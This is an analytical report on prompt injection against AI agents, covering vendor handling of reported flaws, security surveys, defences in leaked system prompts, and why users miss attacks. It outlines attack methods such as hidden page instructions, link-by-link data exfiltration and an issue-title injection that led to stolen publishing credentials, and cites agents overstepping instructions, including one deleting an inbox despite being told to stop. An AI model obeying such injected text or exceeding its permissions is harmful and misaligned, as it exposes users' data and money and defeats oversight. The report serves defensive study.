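The developers have also moved towards such limits. In June 2026, OpenAI began offering a Lockdown Mode that restricts the network requests an agent hijacked by prompt injection could use to send data out. Stuckey recommended it only for people at elevated risk, because it makes ChatGPT less useful. Willison welcomed it, but inferred that the default settings don't robustly protect against someone determined to steal data.

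OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) goes further. It tells companies to test that untrusted content cannot authorise a sensitive action, and describes instructions to the model as a weak defence on their own. In one example, an agent that pays invoices finds that a subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it. OpenAI wants a separate approval because a renewal is a new contract, even if the vendor and amount are within the agent's limits. By the same principle, the hotel agent would have to stop at the $90 deposit, because the user asked only for a room.

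### What remains in dispute

Experts disagree less about the facts than headlines suggest. David C, chasepd, GoGwilt, Meta and OpenAI all accept that an injection will sometimes succeed and recommend limiting what the model can reach. Schneier, who calls the problem unsolvable, also co-wrote a Lawfare article on Brodt and colleagues' kill chain, whose later stages give defenders further chances to stop an attack. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025), by researchers from Google, Meta, Gray Swan and several universities, recommends applying established security practice to agents, starting with a realistic model of the attacker before building the system.

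Experts describe the risk of prompt injection in similar terms but disagree about how to judge it. OpenAI's critics did not list victims in response to its December post. The OECD's *OpenAI Admits Ongoing Security Risks from Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic AI* (2025) classed the matter as a "hazard", meaning it could plausibly lead to harm, because no one had reported a specific harm.

Experts disagree about whether to judge severity by the average loss or the worst case. Suppose that one hotel booking in 10,000 ends in fraud. If each fraud costs $90, the average cost is less than one cent per booking. If the attacker can empty a card of $10,000, the average is still only $1, but an unlucky user loses the full $10,000. OpenAI's aim of reducing risk over time fits the average, while David C and Schneier are concerned with the worst case. A $400 card limit would reduce the worst loss to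 $400 and the average to at most four cents. Designers could set that limit without settling how often attacks succeed, which is why people on every side recommend limits.

Experts disagree about whether to judge the security of the model or of the whole system. Schneier wrote in August 2025 that there were "zero agentic AI systems that are secure against these attacks" (quoted in Willison, 2025). By that standard, the hotel agent with a $400 card is insecure, because an attacker can still fool it. Meta would judge the agent by what the attacker gains, and chasepd would ask whether the payment service had sensible rules. A system can fail Schneier's standard and pass the other two. Judging the whole system is more useful for deciding whether to deploy a particular agent, but judging the model matters more for predicting what will happen as thousands of developers connect the same model to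 tools, since many of them will set poor limits.

**How attackers will adapt.** OpenAI expects to stay ahead because it has more computing power than outsiders, knows its own defences and can read the agent's private reasoning. That last advantage may be less secure than it looks. In August 2026, Willison described research in which outsiders recovered hidden reasoning from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models. The companies returned the reasoning to customers in encrypted form, and the researchers fed it to a weaker model from the same company, which they tricked into writing it out. The attack stopped working after the researchers reported it. The episode supports both OpenAI's claim that vendors can respond quickly and Schneier's claim that new attacks will keep coming. It is unclear whether each new attack will be harder to find than the last. If so, many criminals will give up, even though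 the supply of possible attacks never runs out.

**Who bears the loss**

A vendor can treat fraud as a small cost spread over millions of bookings, but a user whose card an attacker empties can't. OpenAI's guide for companies states that whoever deployed an agent "remains responsible for the outcome". OpenAI's December post tells users how to protect themselves but doesn't mention reimbursing anyone whose agent sends money to an attacker. GoGwilt's first recommendation is for companies to protect themselves through their terms of use. It is easier to call a remaining risk acceptable when somebody else will pay for it. Government agencies and independent critics can have the opposite bias, because they lose nothing by advising against an agent that would have been safe and useful.

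### How vendors handle reports

Whenever a researcher reports an injection, the vendor has to take a position on these questions by deciding whether it counts as a flaw, whether to pay for the report, and what to change. Researchers chose to publicise most of the known cases, so these probably overrepresent serious flaws and unhappy researchers.

As Willison noted, Microsoft treated EchoLeak as a conventional vulnerability, with a CVE number and a fix. EchoLeak's severity scores apply to one way of stealing data from one product, not to prompt injection in general. Thacker wants people to make roughly this distinction.

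The email application Superhuman had a similar problem in January 2026. A hostile email got its assistant to send the contents of dozens of other messages, some of them financial, legal or medical, to an attacker's Google Form. The application allowed images to load from a Google address, and a request to that address could also submit the form. Willison credits Superhuman with treating the report as a high-priority incident and fixing the problem. He identifies the rule allowing those images as the root cause, so critics who stress the architecture and those who stress the application would agree on what to fix first.

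Anthropic fixed a flaw in its Claude chatbot but did not pay for the report. Claude could open only web addresses that the user had typed, that a search had returned, or that appeared on a page it had already opened. In July 2026, Ayush Paul showed how to abuse the last of these. His site told Claude to look up its user's profile by following links one letter at a time, and the sequence of links revealed the user's name, home city and employer to him. According to Willison, Anthropic said it had already found the problem internally, and it stopped Claude from following links on pages it had opened. The refusal to pay was about who found the flaw first, so it isn't evidence that Anthropic considered the flaw minor.

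Other reported flaws have no simple fix. Håkon Måløy found that hidden instructions in a Word document could get Microsoft's Copilot to copy them into new documents, which then spread them further. Microsoft had 144 days to respond before he published, but Willison reports that no mitigation covers the full class of attack. In the summer of 2025, Rehberger reported flaws in many AI products, and Willison found that an "alarming" number remained unfixed after the usual 90 or 120 days. A slow response alone doesn't show whether a vendor thinks the risk is low or agrees with David C and has no complete fix to offer.

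The most damaging delay was at Cline, which makes a coding assistant. Cline had set up an AI agent to sort the problem reports that anyone could file on its GitHub page. Adnan Khan found that an instruction in a report's title could make the agent install and run an attacker's software. The agent had no access to the passwords for publishing new versions of Cline, so someone assessing only the agent's permissions would have expected limited damage. But the agent shared a store of temporary files with the system that published them. An attacker could plant a file there, wait for the publishing system to load it, and steal the passwords.

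Willison reports that Cline failed to deal with Khan's warning promptly and that an anonymous attacker then exploited the flaw to publish an unauthorised version of the product. This was a confirmed compromise of a real company, but the attacker only made the new version install OpenClaw, a legitimate AI assistant. The attacker could have used the same access to deliver something much worse. Cline had limited what its agent could reach directly but missed an indirect route through another system.

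## How seriously do organisations, developers and users take the risk?

Cline received a specific warning about its own product and failed to deal with it promptly. Researchers can find out how seriously other organisations take prompt injection by asking them or by looking at what they do. Asking is easier, and security companies publish many surveys, but most of the questions are about AI security in general. Behaviour is harder to count but usually better evidence, because an organisation can call a risk serious without accepting the expense and inconvenience of protecting its systems.

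### What security leaders say

In a World Economic Forum survey, 87% of respondents said that AI vulnerabilities had increased over the past year, followed by 77% for fraud and phishing. *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026) describes the 87% as having "identified AI-related vulnerabilities as the fastest-growing cyber risk" of 2025. However, the World Economic Forum asked only whether each risk had increased, decreased or stayed the same, so the results don't show which risk respondents thought was growing fastest.

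The description of the figure changed again as people repeated it. The accompanying press release, the World Economic Forum's *New Report* (2026), says 87% of respondents "experienced rising AI-related vulnerabilities", which presents their opinion about a trend as something that happened to them. *Beware the poisoned prompt*, by Anna Collard of the security training company KnowBe4, describes the 87% as concerned with AI-related vulnerabilities "including prompt injection". Prompt injection is an AI-related vulnerability, so the phrase isn't false, but the answers don't show how many respondents had it in mind.

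The Forum also asked about concerns specific to generative AI. Data leaks came first with 34%, up from 22% a year earlier, while advances in attackers' capabilities fell from 47% to 29%. The figure for data leaks doesn't isolate prompt injection either, because data can leak through a hijacked agent or through an employee who pastes a contract into a chatbot. Darktrace's *State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) finds that 92% of security professionals are concerned about the impact of AI agents, but that could include anything from prompt injection to an agent's own mistakes.

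Gartner (2025), a research and advisory company, asked 302 cybersecurity leaders a narrower question between March and May 2025. Of these, 32% said their organisations had experienced an attack on an AI application through its prompt, and 62% reported a deepfake attack. The 32% probably includes some jailbreaks, since a customer who gets a company's chatbot to write something offensive has also attacked it through its prompt. It may also include failed attempts.

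In Lakera's *2025 GenAI Security Readiness Report* (2025), only 15% of respondents reported any security incident involving generative AI in the past year. Prompt injection was among the most common types, along with data leaks and biased outputs. The figure is less than half of Gartner's, even though Lakera's category is broader and Lakera, which sells protection against prompt injection, might be expected to report a higher figure. The two companies surveyed different people, but the wording may also matter, because a security team that blocks a hostile prompt might call it an attack but not an incident.

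Kiteworks' *AI Security Threats Surge* reports a much higher figure from a third survey, conducted by Traceable by Harness, which sells application security. In that survey of 500 security practitioners and decision-makers, prompt injection topped the list of attack types at 76%.

These percentages can't be averaged into an estimate of how often attacks happen. If many of Lakera's incidents were prompt injections, even the lowest percentage is hard to reconcile with the small number of public cases. Companies have little reason to publicise a minor incident, so there could easily be more incidents than the public record shows. Respondents may also use the term loosely. A survey that asked them to describe their most recent case, including whether an outsider's text caused the model to act and what was lost, would help to distinguish between these explanations.

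The clearest evidence of concern about prompt injection itself is still the OWASP vote, in which practitioners ranked it first. But a ranking doesn't measure how worried the voters are, or how much usefulness they would give up to reduce the risk.

### What organisations do

The World Economic Forum has better evidence on behaviour than on concern, because it asked the same question about behaviour in two consecutive years. The share of organisations with a process to assess the security of AI tools before deploying them rose from 37% in 2025 to 64% in 2026. In the 2026 survey, 40% of all organisations reviewed their tools periodically and 24% assessed them only once. The answers don't show whether these assessments include prompt injection or would detect it.

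The most quoted figure about defences against prompt injection comes from VentureBeat's *OpenAI admits that prompt injection is here to stay*. VentureBeat surveyed 100 technical decision-makers and reported that 34.7% of organisations had deployed dedicated defences. That percentage matches 34 out of 98, so perhaps two of the 100 people skipped the question. If those 98 were a random sample, the true share could plausibly be between about 25% and 45%.

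VentureBeat asked whether organisations had "purchased and implemented dedicated solutions for prompt filtering and abuse detection". A company that built its own filter might answer no. So might one that has banned AI browsers and given its agents no way to send data out, although it may be safer than one that has bought a filter and connected its agents to everything. VentureBeat describes the 65.3% that didn't answer yes as operating without dedicated protection, but that figure includes people who couldn't confirm whether their organisation had such a product. The survey measures how many companies are known to have bought a type of product, which is only loosely related to how many have protected themselves.

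People in the same organisation may disagree about what protection it has. ASIS International's *From Data Theft Security Control Doubts* describes a survey that asked whether respondents' organisations had tools or processes to respond to misuse that leads to data leaks and prompt injections. Among senior executives, 65% said yes, compared with 35% of staff. Executives may believe in protections that nobody has installed, or staff may not know what the company has bought. In either case, surveys of mainly leaders will probably show more protection than surveys of the people who run the systems.

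Companies also tend to deploy AI before they finish securing it. Pynt's *The GenAI Application Security Report* surveyed 250 engineering and security leaders in North America and Europe in September 2025. Three-quarters of their organisations used language models in applications for customers, and nearly half had connected models to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol in live products. A quarter were still setting up dedicated security for those connections while customers were already using them. Pynt, like most sponsors of these surveys, has a commercial interest in the finding.

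TechInformed reports on a January 2026 survey by the security company Proofpoint, which covered more than 1,400 security professionals in 12 countries. Half of the organisations with AI security controls had still had a suspicious or confirmed AI-related incident. This doesn't show that the controls failed, because some organisations may have added them in response to an incident, and companies with good monitoring will notice incidents that others miss.

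A more direct test is whether a company repairs the flaws it knows about. The security consultancy Cobalt pays testers to break into its clients' systems. According to CSO Online's *Pen tests show AI security flaws far more severe* (2026), Cobalt's testers rated 32% of their findings in AI and language model systems as high risk, compared with 13% in security tests generally. Clients had fixed only 38% of the high-risk flaws in language model applications, the lowest share for any type of application. These figures cover all kinds of flaws. If many of the unfixed ones are prompt injections, the low repair rate could mean that clients don't take them seriously, or that no complete fix exists. If David C's argument is right, even careful companies would have a low repair rate. Cobalt could distinguish between these explanations by checking whether clients with unfixed flaws had reduced what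 the application could access.

Companies also pay outsiders to find these flaws. SonnyLabs, a website about AI security, cites figures from HackerOne, which runs reward programmes for reporting flaws. In 2025, valid reports of prompt injection rose by 540%, while reports of all AI vulnerabilities rose by 210%. If both figures cover the same programmes and period, prompt injection roughly doubled its share of AI vulnerability reports. Rewards for AI flaws reached $2.1 million, more than four times the previous year's amount. The rise in reports could come from more researchers looking, more products to test or more companies inviting reports, so it doesn't measure how much more dangerous the products have become. But it does show that many companies now think reports of prompt injection are worth paying for.

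### What developers write

There is little research on how developers think about prompt injection. Interview studies with people who build on language models are rare, and most surveys reach security leaders instead. In one informal test, the creator of VibeWrench, a prompt-scanning tool, tested the system prompts of 50 small applications and concluded that developers treat the prompt as configuration. This is weak evidence about professional developers, because the creator was promoting the scanner and most of the applications were side projects or experiments.

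What developers write is easier to study than what they think. Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis (2026), in *Configuration, Not Conscience*, analysed 407 system prompts from 62 vendors, which they took from four public collections in June and July 2026. Anthropic had published 31 of the prompts itself. Outsiders had extracted or reconstructed the rest. For each vendor, the researchers selected the longest prompt of each type, such as chat assistant or coding agent, which gave 95 prompts. They then used software to search these for five techniques:

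- an instruction not to reveal the prompt
- a ranking of whose instructions take priority
- tags that mark outside text as data only
- an instruction to ignore commands inside such text
- an explicit refusal of jailbreaks

Prompts from 35 of the 62 vendors (56%) contained at least one technique. Seven vendors combined three or more, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and six combined exactly two, including Microsoft and Perplexity. Notion used only a ranking of instructions and Vercel used only tags. Most of the 35 relied on non-disclosure alone.

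An instruction to keep the prompt secret does not protect a user whose assistant reads a hostile email. Excluding the vendors that had only this instruction leaves about 15 of the 35, or a quarter of all the vendors. The instruction's value for secrecy is also doubtful, since Patsakis and colleagues point out that most of the prompts they collected had leaked.

Language that explicitly separates trusted instructions from untrusted text made up only 0.2% of the words the researchers classified, compared with 58% for instructions about tools and procedures. The 0.2% probably understates how much of the text is protective, because the software assigned each paragraph to a single category. A warning about hostile web pages in a long paragraph about the browser tool would count as tool instructions. Some tool instructions also limit the damage from an injection without mentioning one, for example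 by requiring the user's approval before an agent deletes files. The share of words doesn't measure how well the protective language works either, since a single sentence can be as effective as a page.

The prompts that Patsakis and colleagues compared most closely suggest that some developers write more instructions against prompt injection when their product is more exposed to it. Anthropic's Chrome extension and Perplexity's browser assistant both read pages written by strangers. Both prompts set out whose instructions take priority, tell the model to treat web pages and emails as untrusted, and list injection patterns to watch for. 40% of the five-word sequences in one prompt also appear in the other, but the researchers couldn't determine whether one company borrowed from the other or both followed a common convention.

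The count of defences in leaked prompts is better evidence of whether the people writing the prompts considered hostile text than of how well they protected their users. A vendor whose prompt has no defence may still filter text before the model reads it, restrict the model's tools or rely on the model maker's training. A defence in the prompt may not make the product safe, since OpenAI considers instructions to the model a weak defence on their own. The leaked prompts may also be incomplete or altered, and the software can miss a defence in unusual wording. A minority of vendors included text in their prompts that could help against indirect injection.

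### What users do

Users of AI browsers or coding agents have also rarely been surveyed about prompt injection. The best evidence about users is Anthropic's permission experiment, in which few testers refused the dangerous command. The experiment measured attention at least as much as attitude, since someone who considers prompt injection a grave danger can still approve a command without reading it. The testers may also have been less careful than they would be with their own files.

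Auto Mode is now the default in Claude Code, so a count of users who let the agent work without asking for approval would mostly reflect Anthropic's decision. The number who change the setting, in either direction, would be better evidence of what users want.

The share of ChatGPT users who turn on Lockdown Mode would measure concern better than most survey answers, because users who turn it on give up some usefulness for protection. But OpenAI doesn't recommend the mode for most people, so low uptake could mean that users are following its advice rather than dismissing the danger.

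### The 73% claim

Articles about prompt injection often claim that 73% of AI systems in use are vulnerable to it. The figure would be important if it were sound, because it appears to measure exposure across real products. The earliest dated copy found in a search is in Orchestrator Dev's *The Hidden Attack Surface* (10 January 2026).

Many later copies credit OWASP. They include Vectra AI's *Prompt injection explained*, Prem AI's *Prompt Injection Attacks in 2025*, Collard's article, and a post by Hive Security. ENERGENAI, a company whose article describes its analyst as an autonomous AI, specifically credits OWASP's 2026 list. Others credit Cisco, the network equipment company, including AI for Orgs' *AI Security Threat Report* (2026) and SoftwareSeni. The meaning of the number also varies:

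| Source | What the 73% describes | Credited to |
|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator Dev | Production systems that are vulnerable | No source beside the figure |
| Vectra AI | Audited deployments in which prompt injection "appears" ("over 73%") | OWASP |
| Prem AI, Collard | Audited deployments in which prompt injection "appears" | OWASP |
| Hive Security | Deployments assessed in 2025 with exploitable flaws | OWASP |
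| ENERGENAI | Production systems that are vulnerable | OWASP's 2026 list |
| AI for Orgs | Production deployments that are vulnerable | Cisco |
| SoftwareSeni | Audited deployments with weaknesses, "regardless of model type" | Cisco |

No original study turned up under either name. OWASP is an unlikely source because it didn't base its 2025 or 2026 list on audits of deployments. ENERGENAI's attribution can't be right as it stands, because its article was online by March 2026 and OWASP didn't publish the 2026 list until August. Vectra AI, Prem AI, Collard, Hive Security and SoftwareSeni don't say who the auditors were, how many deployments they examined or what they counted as vulnerable.

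Obsidian Security's *Prompt Injection Attacks on AI Agents* has almost the same sentence as Vectra AI, also credited to OWASP, but in its version prompt injection appears "consistently" across audited deployments. Somebody may have replaced that vague word with a number, or Obsidian may have removed a number that it couldn't support.

The credit to Cisco could be a copying error. Vectra AI follows the 73% with two figures from Cisco's *State of AI Security 2026*, which found that 83% of organisations plan to deploy agents and 29% feel ready to do so securely, and a reader could easily have attributed all three to Cisco. SoftwareSeni also quotes an unrelated result that layered defences cut an attack success rate from 73.2% to 8.7%. Someone may have mistaken this rate for the share of systems that are vulnerable, although the similar numbers could be a coincidence. AI Advisory Practice makes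 a similar claim, that 74% of enterprise applications had at least one exploitable injection flaw in a security review, and also names no study for it.

The 73% figure has no source, but it may still come from a real audit in which auditors broke into that share of the systems they tested. Even then, it would be hard to interpret without knowing how persistent the auditors were. Persistent auditors might break every system, as the participants in Gray Swan's competitions did, while auditors who stopped after ten standard attacks would break far fewer. The figure would also depend on whether they counted any departure from instructions or only those that gave an attacker something valuable.

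Prem AI and Hive Security both follow the 73% with VentureBeat's 34.7%, without naming VentureBeat. Together, the two figures are weak evidence that most systems are open to attack and only a third of companies have done anything about it, because the 73% has no known sample and the 34.7% comes from about 98 people's answers to a question about buying software. ENERGENAI instead pairs the 73% with a claim that 67% of enterprise teams deploy defences, nearly twice VentureBeat's share, and concludes that the defences don't work. The same unsourced figure is therefore used to suggest both that companies neglect the risk and that most of them take it seriously but fail to stop it.

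## What shapes developers' and users' judgement of the risk?

A figure like the 73% can spread without a source partly because few readers have any experience to check it against. Most people who use an assistant have never knowingly encountered a prompt injection, so they judge the risk by things like how useful the assistant is, which stories they remember, and whether anything on the screen looks wrong. Psychologists have studied these kinds of judgements since the 1970s, mostly for hazards such as nuclear power and pesticides.

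### Dread, memory and liking

The psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues asked people to rate many hazards on various characteristics, and found that two dimensions explained most of the differences. One is dread, which is high for hazards that seem uncontrollable, catastrophic or unfairly imposed. The other is the unknown, which is high for hazards that are new, hard to observe or slow to take effect. The public tended to rate hazards they dreaded as high risk, while experts' ratings followed expected deaths more closely.

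On Slovic's scales, prompt injection should score high on unknown risk, because it is new and victims rarely see it happen. It probably scores low on dread for someone who chose to install an email assistant and can switch it off. No published ratings turned up, so this is a guess. If it is right, practitioners and users may disagree partly because practitioners picture a worm spreading through a company's email, while users picture a bad summary.

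People also judge an event to be more likely when examples come easily to mind, a tendency that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman called the availability heuristic. It may lead users who can't name a victim of prompt injection to think that attacks don't happen, and security researchers who read about a new attack every week to think that they happen constantly.

A third finding is that people who see high benefit in a technology tend to see low risk in it. Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000), in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, argue that real-world risk and benefit should, if anything, rise together, because people rarely tolerate a dangerous activity that brings little benefit. Alhakami and Slovic had found in 1994 that the pattern depended on how people felt about an activity, with those who liked it judging its risks to be low and its benefits to be high.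 But careful people could produce the same pattern by weighing risk against benefit and giving the net result as their answer to both questions.

To rule this out, Finucane and colleagues gave people information about either a technology's risks or its benefits, but not both. Just over 200 American students rated the risks and benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives on ten-point scales. Each student then read a short passage about each technology and rated its risks and benefits again. Students who read that nuclear power had a good safety record lowered their average risk rating from 7.48 to 6.61. They also raised their average benefit rating from 5.25 to 6.02, although the passage did not mention benefits.

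Average ratings moved in the predicted direction in ten of the twelve combinations of technology and passage, but individual ratings were less consistent. The passage changed the rating it was meant to change only half the time. In those cases, the other rating moved as predicted 45% of the time and the opposite way 23% of the time. In a separate experiment, students with about five seconds for each rating linked high benefit with low risk more strongly than students with no time limit.

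A developer who has just watched a coding agent save a week's work may therefore underrate its risks, especially when deciding quickly. The same mechanism could work in reverse, so that a frightening account of an attack makes readers underrate how useful an assistant is. Both are conjectures, since no experiment has tested them for prompt injection. The evidence for more specific influences varies:

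| Influence | Effect on perceived risk | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Expecting a filter to fix the problem | Lowers | Conjectured |
| Confusing injection with jailbreaks | Lowers | Conjectured |
| Trivial demonstrations | Lowers | Conjectured |
| Unclear responsibility | Lowers | Conjectured |
| Pressure to ship | Lowers | Shown weakly for other security risks |
| Losses that fall on others | Lowers, or reduces the incentive to act | Shown for other security risks |
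| Hidden payloads | Lowers | Shown for prompt injection |
| A hijacked agent that looks normal | Lowers | Shown for prompt injection |
| Trust in a fluent assistant | Lowers | Shown for prompt injection, as a correlation |
| Repeated requests that say little | Lowers attention | Shown for other security risks |
| Vendors that sell defences | Raises | Conjectured |
| Vivid demonstrations | Raises | Conjectured |
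| Headlines that merge demonstrations with attacks | Raises | Conjectured |

### Why developers may underrate the risk

A developer who has fixed SQL injection with parameterised queries may expect a filter to do the same for prompt injection. David C reports meeting this assumption among web security professionals, but nobody has measured how common it is. A developer's own tests could easily reinforce it, because a filter will probably block all of the few well-known phrases they try, such as "ignore all previous instructions". An adaptive attack would give a very different result, but few developers are likely to try one.

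Confusing prompt injection with jailbreaks can similarly mislead developers. A developer who thinks the danger is a rude or dangerous answer will test whether the assistant refuses to give one, but may never test whether a stranger's email can make it forward mail. Willison has observed this confusion, and GoGwilt's published definition of prompt injection as misuse by users is an example. Researchers could find out how much the confusion matters by asking developers to sort examples into the two categories and estimate the possible loss from each.

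Many well-known demonstrations have also had silly results, such as an abandoned translation or a chatbot that answers as a gerbil. Because these are easy to remember, developers who have seen them are likely, by the availability heuristic, to think of prompt injection as a nuisance. They would be mistaken, because researchers often choose a harmless payload out of caution, and an instruction that makes an assistant write a poem gets into the model by the same route as one that makes it delete files.

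**Who is responsible.** Three parties can reduce the risk of an email assistant. The model's developer can train the model so that fewer attacks succeed, the company that builds the application decides which tools the model gets, and the user decides whether to connect a mailbox with ten years of private messages. Each can reasonably think that somebody else has dealt with the problem. For example, the application's builder may read that attacks succeed 0.2% of the time and see no need to limit the tools, while the model's developer may have assumed that builders would limit them. The argument over whether prompt injection is a "vulnerability" is partly about who is responsible for it. Nobody has tested whether shared responsibility leads developers to rate the risk lower.

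Better evidence about losses that fall on others comes from an older security problem, cash machine fraud. When customers disputed a withdrawal, American banks generally had to prove them wrong or refund them, while British customers usually had to prove that the bank was wrong. According to the security engineer Ross Anderson, British banks became careless and suffered more fraud than American banks, despite spending more on security. An application builder whose users bear the losses from a hijacked assistant has a similar incentive to be careless. But such a builder might judge the risk accurately and still do little about it, so weak protection alone can't show that a company has underestimated the danger.

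Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners about the permissions they give to AI agents and surveyed another 115. Time pressure was one factor in how closely they oversaw an agent. One interviewee complained that clicking every ten seconds "kind of defeats the point of being faster". This evidence comes from developers' own accounts of using agents. A team deciding whether to delay a product launch may well reason the same way, but that is conjecture.

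### Why reading feels safe

Practitioners in the same survey were wary of actions that change something. About three-quarters said they checked requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully than other requests. Nearly all of them (98.1%) were more willing to grant read-only access.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern among 203 developers who use coding agents. Of seven types of action, developers most often approved access to the internet, external services or connected tools without close review (36%), and least often approved reading passwords and other sensitive files this way (21%).

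Treating read-only access as low-risk makes sense if the worry is that the agent will make a mistake, because an agent that only reads can't delete anything. But reading is also how an injected instruction reaches the agent. Internet access can supply two parts of Willison's lethal trifecta: exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. A developer who judges each request separately may approve every part of an attack because no single request looks dangerous.

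Salerno and colleagues report other habits that do protect against injection by limiting what a hijacked agent can do, though practitioners may have adopted them for other reasons. More than 80% of practitioners were more willing to grant permission in an isolated environment, and 62% said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data.

### Do people notice a hijacked agent?

Users often can't see the attacker's instruction. *Building Browser Agents* (2025) describes a demonstration attack on Comet, Perplexity's AI browser. Researchers at Brave, a rival browser company, hid instructions in white text on a white background and in comments in a page's code. When the user asked for a summary of the page, Comet fetched one-time passwords from the user's email or opened banking sites.

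People can miss malicious instructions even when the text is visible. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *The Obvious Invisible Threat*, put malicious commands in privacy policies that popped up during ordinary web tasks, such as booking a flight. The attack succeeded 66–74% of the time against agents built on models such as GPT-4o and Claude. When 39 people did the same tasks themselves, 38 (97.4%) accepted the malicious policies. Most people accept privacy policies without reading them, so a user watching the agent's screen would be unlikely to catch this attack.

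The most direct evidence on whether users notice attacks comes from Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*. The researchers recruited 303 people online, who each used an agent for three of nine tasks, such as choosing the best candidate from several CVs. Every task contained an attack. Five used indirect prompt injection, for example a hidden note in a CV that made the agent favour that candidate. The other four tampered with the agent's memory or tools. They later asked participants whether they had noticed anything unusual or questionable, and counted both "yes" and "unsure" as noticing.

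| Warning shown to participants | Noticed something |
|---|---|
| One notice at the start | 8.6% |
| A reminder beside every reply | 20.0% |
| An alert that interrupted the task when the output was suspicious | 25.0% |

Only 2.7% of participants correctly described an attack. Even with an alert that interrupted them, most people reported nothing odd.

Li and colleagues present these figures as shares of participants, but they fit shares of tasks better. The results list 183 people in the first group, who would have done 549 tasks in total, and 47 out of 549 is 8.6%. No whole number of people out of 183 gives that percentage. If the figures are for tasks, between 16 and 47 of the 183 people (9–26%) noticed at least one attack. The paper also describes three randomly assigned groups of about 100 people each, but the results list groups of 183, 60 and 60. These discrepancies make the comparison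 between warnings less reliable than the general finding that people missed most attacks.

Participants weren't necessarily careless. In one task, the agent leaked private information in an automatic reply and then deleted the evidence, which left little to notice. Participants also worked with invented CVs and mailboxes, and people may look harder when the data is their own. On the other hand, the participants had no other work to distract them.

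Technical expertise did not help users notice attacks. Domain professionals noticed 6.8% of attacks in the first group, compared with 9.6% for other users. Li and colleagues call this an "Expert's Paradox" and suggest that experts focus on the quality of the output and trust the agent's process. However, the gap is small enough to be due to chance.

Trust seems to matter more. Before the tasks, 97% of participants had moderate to high trust in AI systems to do tasks correctly, and about three-quarters felt confident that they could spot problems. Those who later noticed an attack had lower initial trust, averaging 3.68 on a five-point scale compared with 3.96 for the others. This is a correlation, and naturally suspicious people may both trust AI less and notice more.

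An agent's fluent output can hide ordinary errors in the same way. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an agent whose work sometimes contained a hidden defect. When they missed the defect, they were often still highly confident, because they had run only general checks or misread evidence of the problem. The experiment involved no attacker, but a hijacked agent's work can look just as complete.

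Missing an attack also affects how people judge the next one. In the study by Li and colleagues, people who had had a bad experience with AI trusted it less than those who hadn't (3.65 compared with 4.30). A user who never notices a hijack has no such experience and will remember the session as having gone well.

### Approval requests

Many agents ask for permission before they act, which should give the user a chance to stop an injected command. But Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people who click "approve" often enough stop paying close attention to what they approve.

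Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the company's experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who caught about 17% of the planted dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Fatigue is a natural explanation for the drop. Another is that testers who click quickly reach 50 requests sooner and were less careful from the start. Either way, fatigue can explain only part of the problem, since testers missed about 83% of the commands even early on.

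The wording of agents' permission requests may explain more of how users judge the risk. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents mishandling files. It attributes 80 of them partly to users who had let the agent act without asking, and 31 to requests that told the user too little. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but a user who approves it allows whatever code the file contains to run.

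People reject requests more often when the requests contain more information. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans that the agent proposes but only 3% of its individual requests, according to Anthropic. The comparison is imperfect, since users may reject a plan only because they prefer another approach, and most individual requests are probably safe.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested requests written in plain language. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. People who had to approve every action blocked about 60% of the seven, a much higher share than Anthropic's testers caught. The plain wording may have helped,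 but it may also have helped that Yan's participants only had to supervise, while Anthropic's testers were busy coding.

Another group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four types of action. They chose "ask" for 81% of the rules, and then approved 67% of the excessive actions that the agent asked about, compared with 40% in the group that reviewed each action individually. The approval rate is still 58% if actions blocked by "never" rules count as refusals. This group saw an average of 11 requests instead of 18, so seeing fewer requests did not make people more careful. Yan assigned some later recruits only to this group, which makes the comparison less reliable than a fully random one.

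The results of both experiments are probably relevant to prompt injection, although neither used it, because an injected action would reach the user through the same kind of request. Anthropic replaced the text of a request, and Yan's agent overstepped without an attacker. An attacker could also make the problem worse. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites Google DeepMind work that anticipates attacks designed to wear users down with requests or to show them harmless-looking summaries. Researchers have not observed these attacks in use.

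### What can make the risk look larger

Companies that sell defences benefit when customers worry about prompt injection. They can make the risk look larger without publishing anything false, by choosing the most alarming payloads, rating them by what the attacker wanted, or leaving out how many pages they searched. Examples include Unit 42's "critical" rating for a command that may never have reached an agent, and the copies of the 73% figure on security companies' websites.

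It is still a conjecture that such material changes what readers believe. Researchers could test it by showing developers the same payload with either a security company's description or Google's more cautious one, then asking them how likely their own employer is to lose money. Security companies have a commercial interest in warning about attacks, but their warnings can still be right, because they see attacks on their customers that outsiders can't. Companies that sell assistants have the opposite incentive, to make the risk look small.

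Vivid demonstrations probably raise perceived risk for the same reason that silly ones lower it. People can easily picture and remember an assistant that spies on its user through Zoom, but they don't notice the millions of summaries produced without incident. Those who remember the attack may forget that researchers carried it out on their own accounts. Security practitioners may be especially prone to this effect because they see many demonstrations in their work. Psychologists have shown that memorable examples affect the perceived risk of other hazards, but have not shown this for prompt injection.

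Headlines can add to the confusion by presenting a demonstration as an attack, or an agent's mistake as the work of an attacker. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent started deleting messages from her real inbox anyway and ignored her when she told it to stop. Yan mentions no attacker, but a reader could easily remember the incident as a hijacking.

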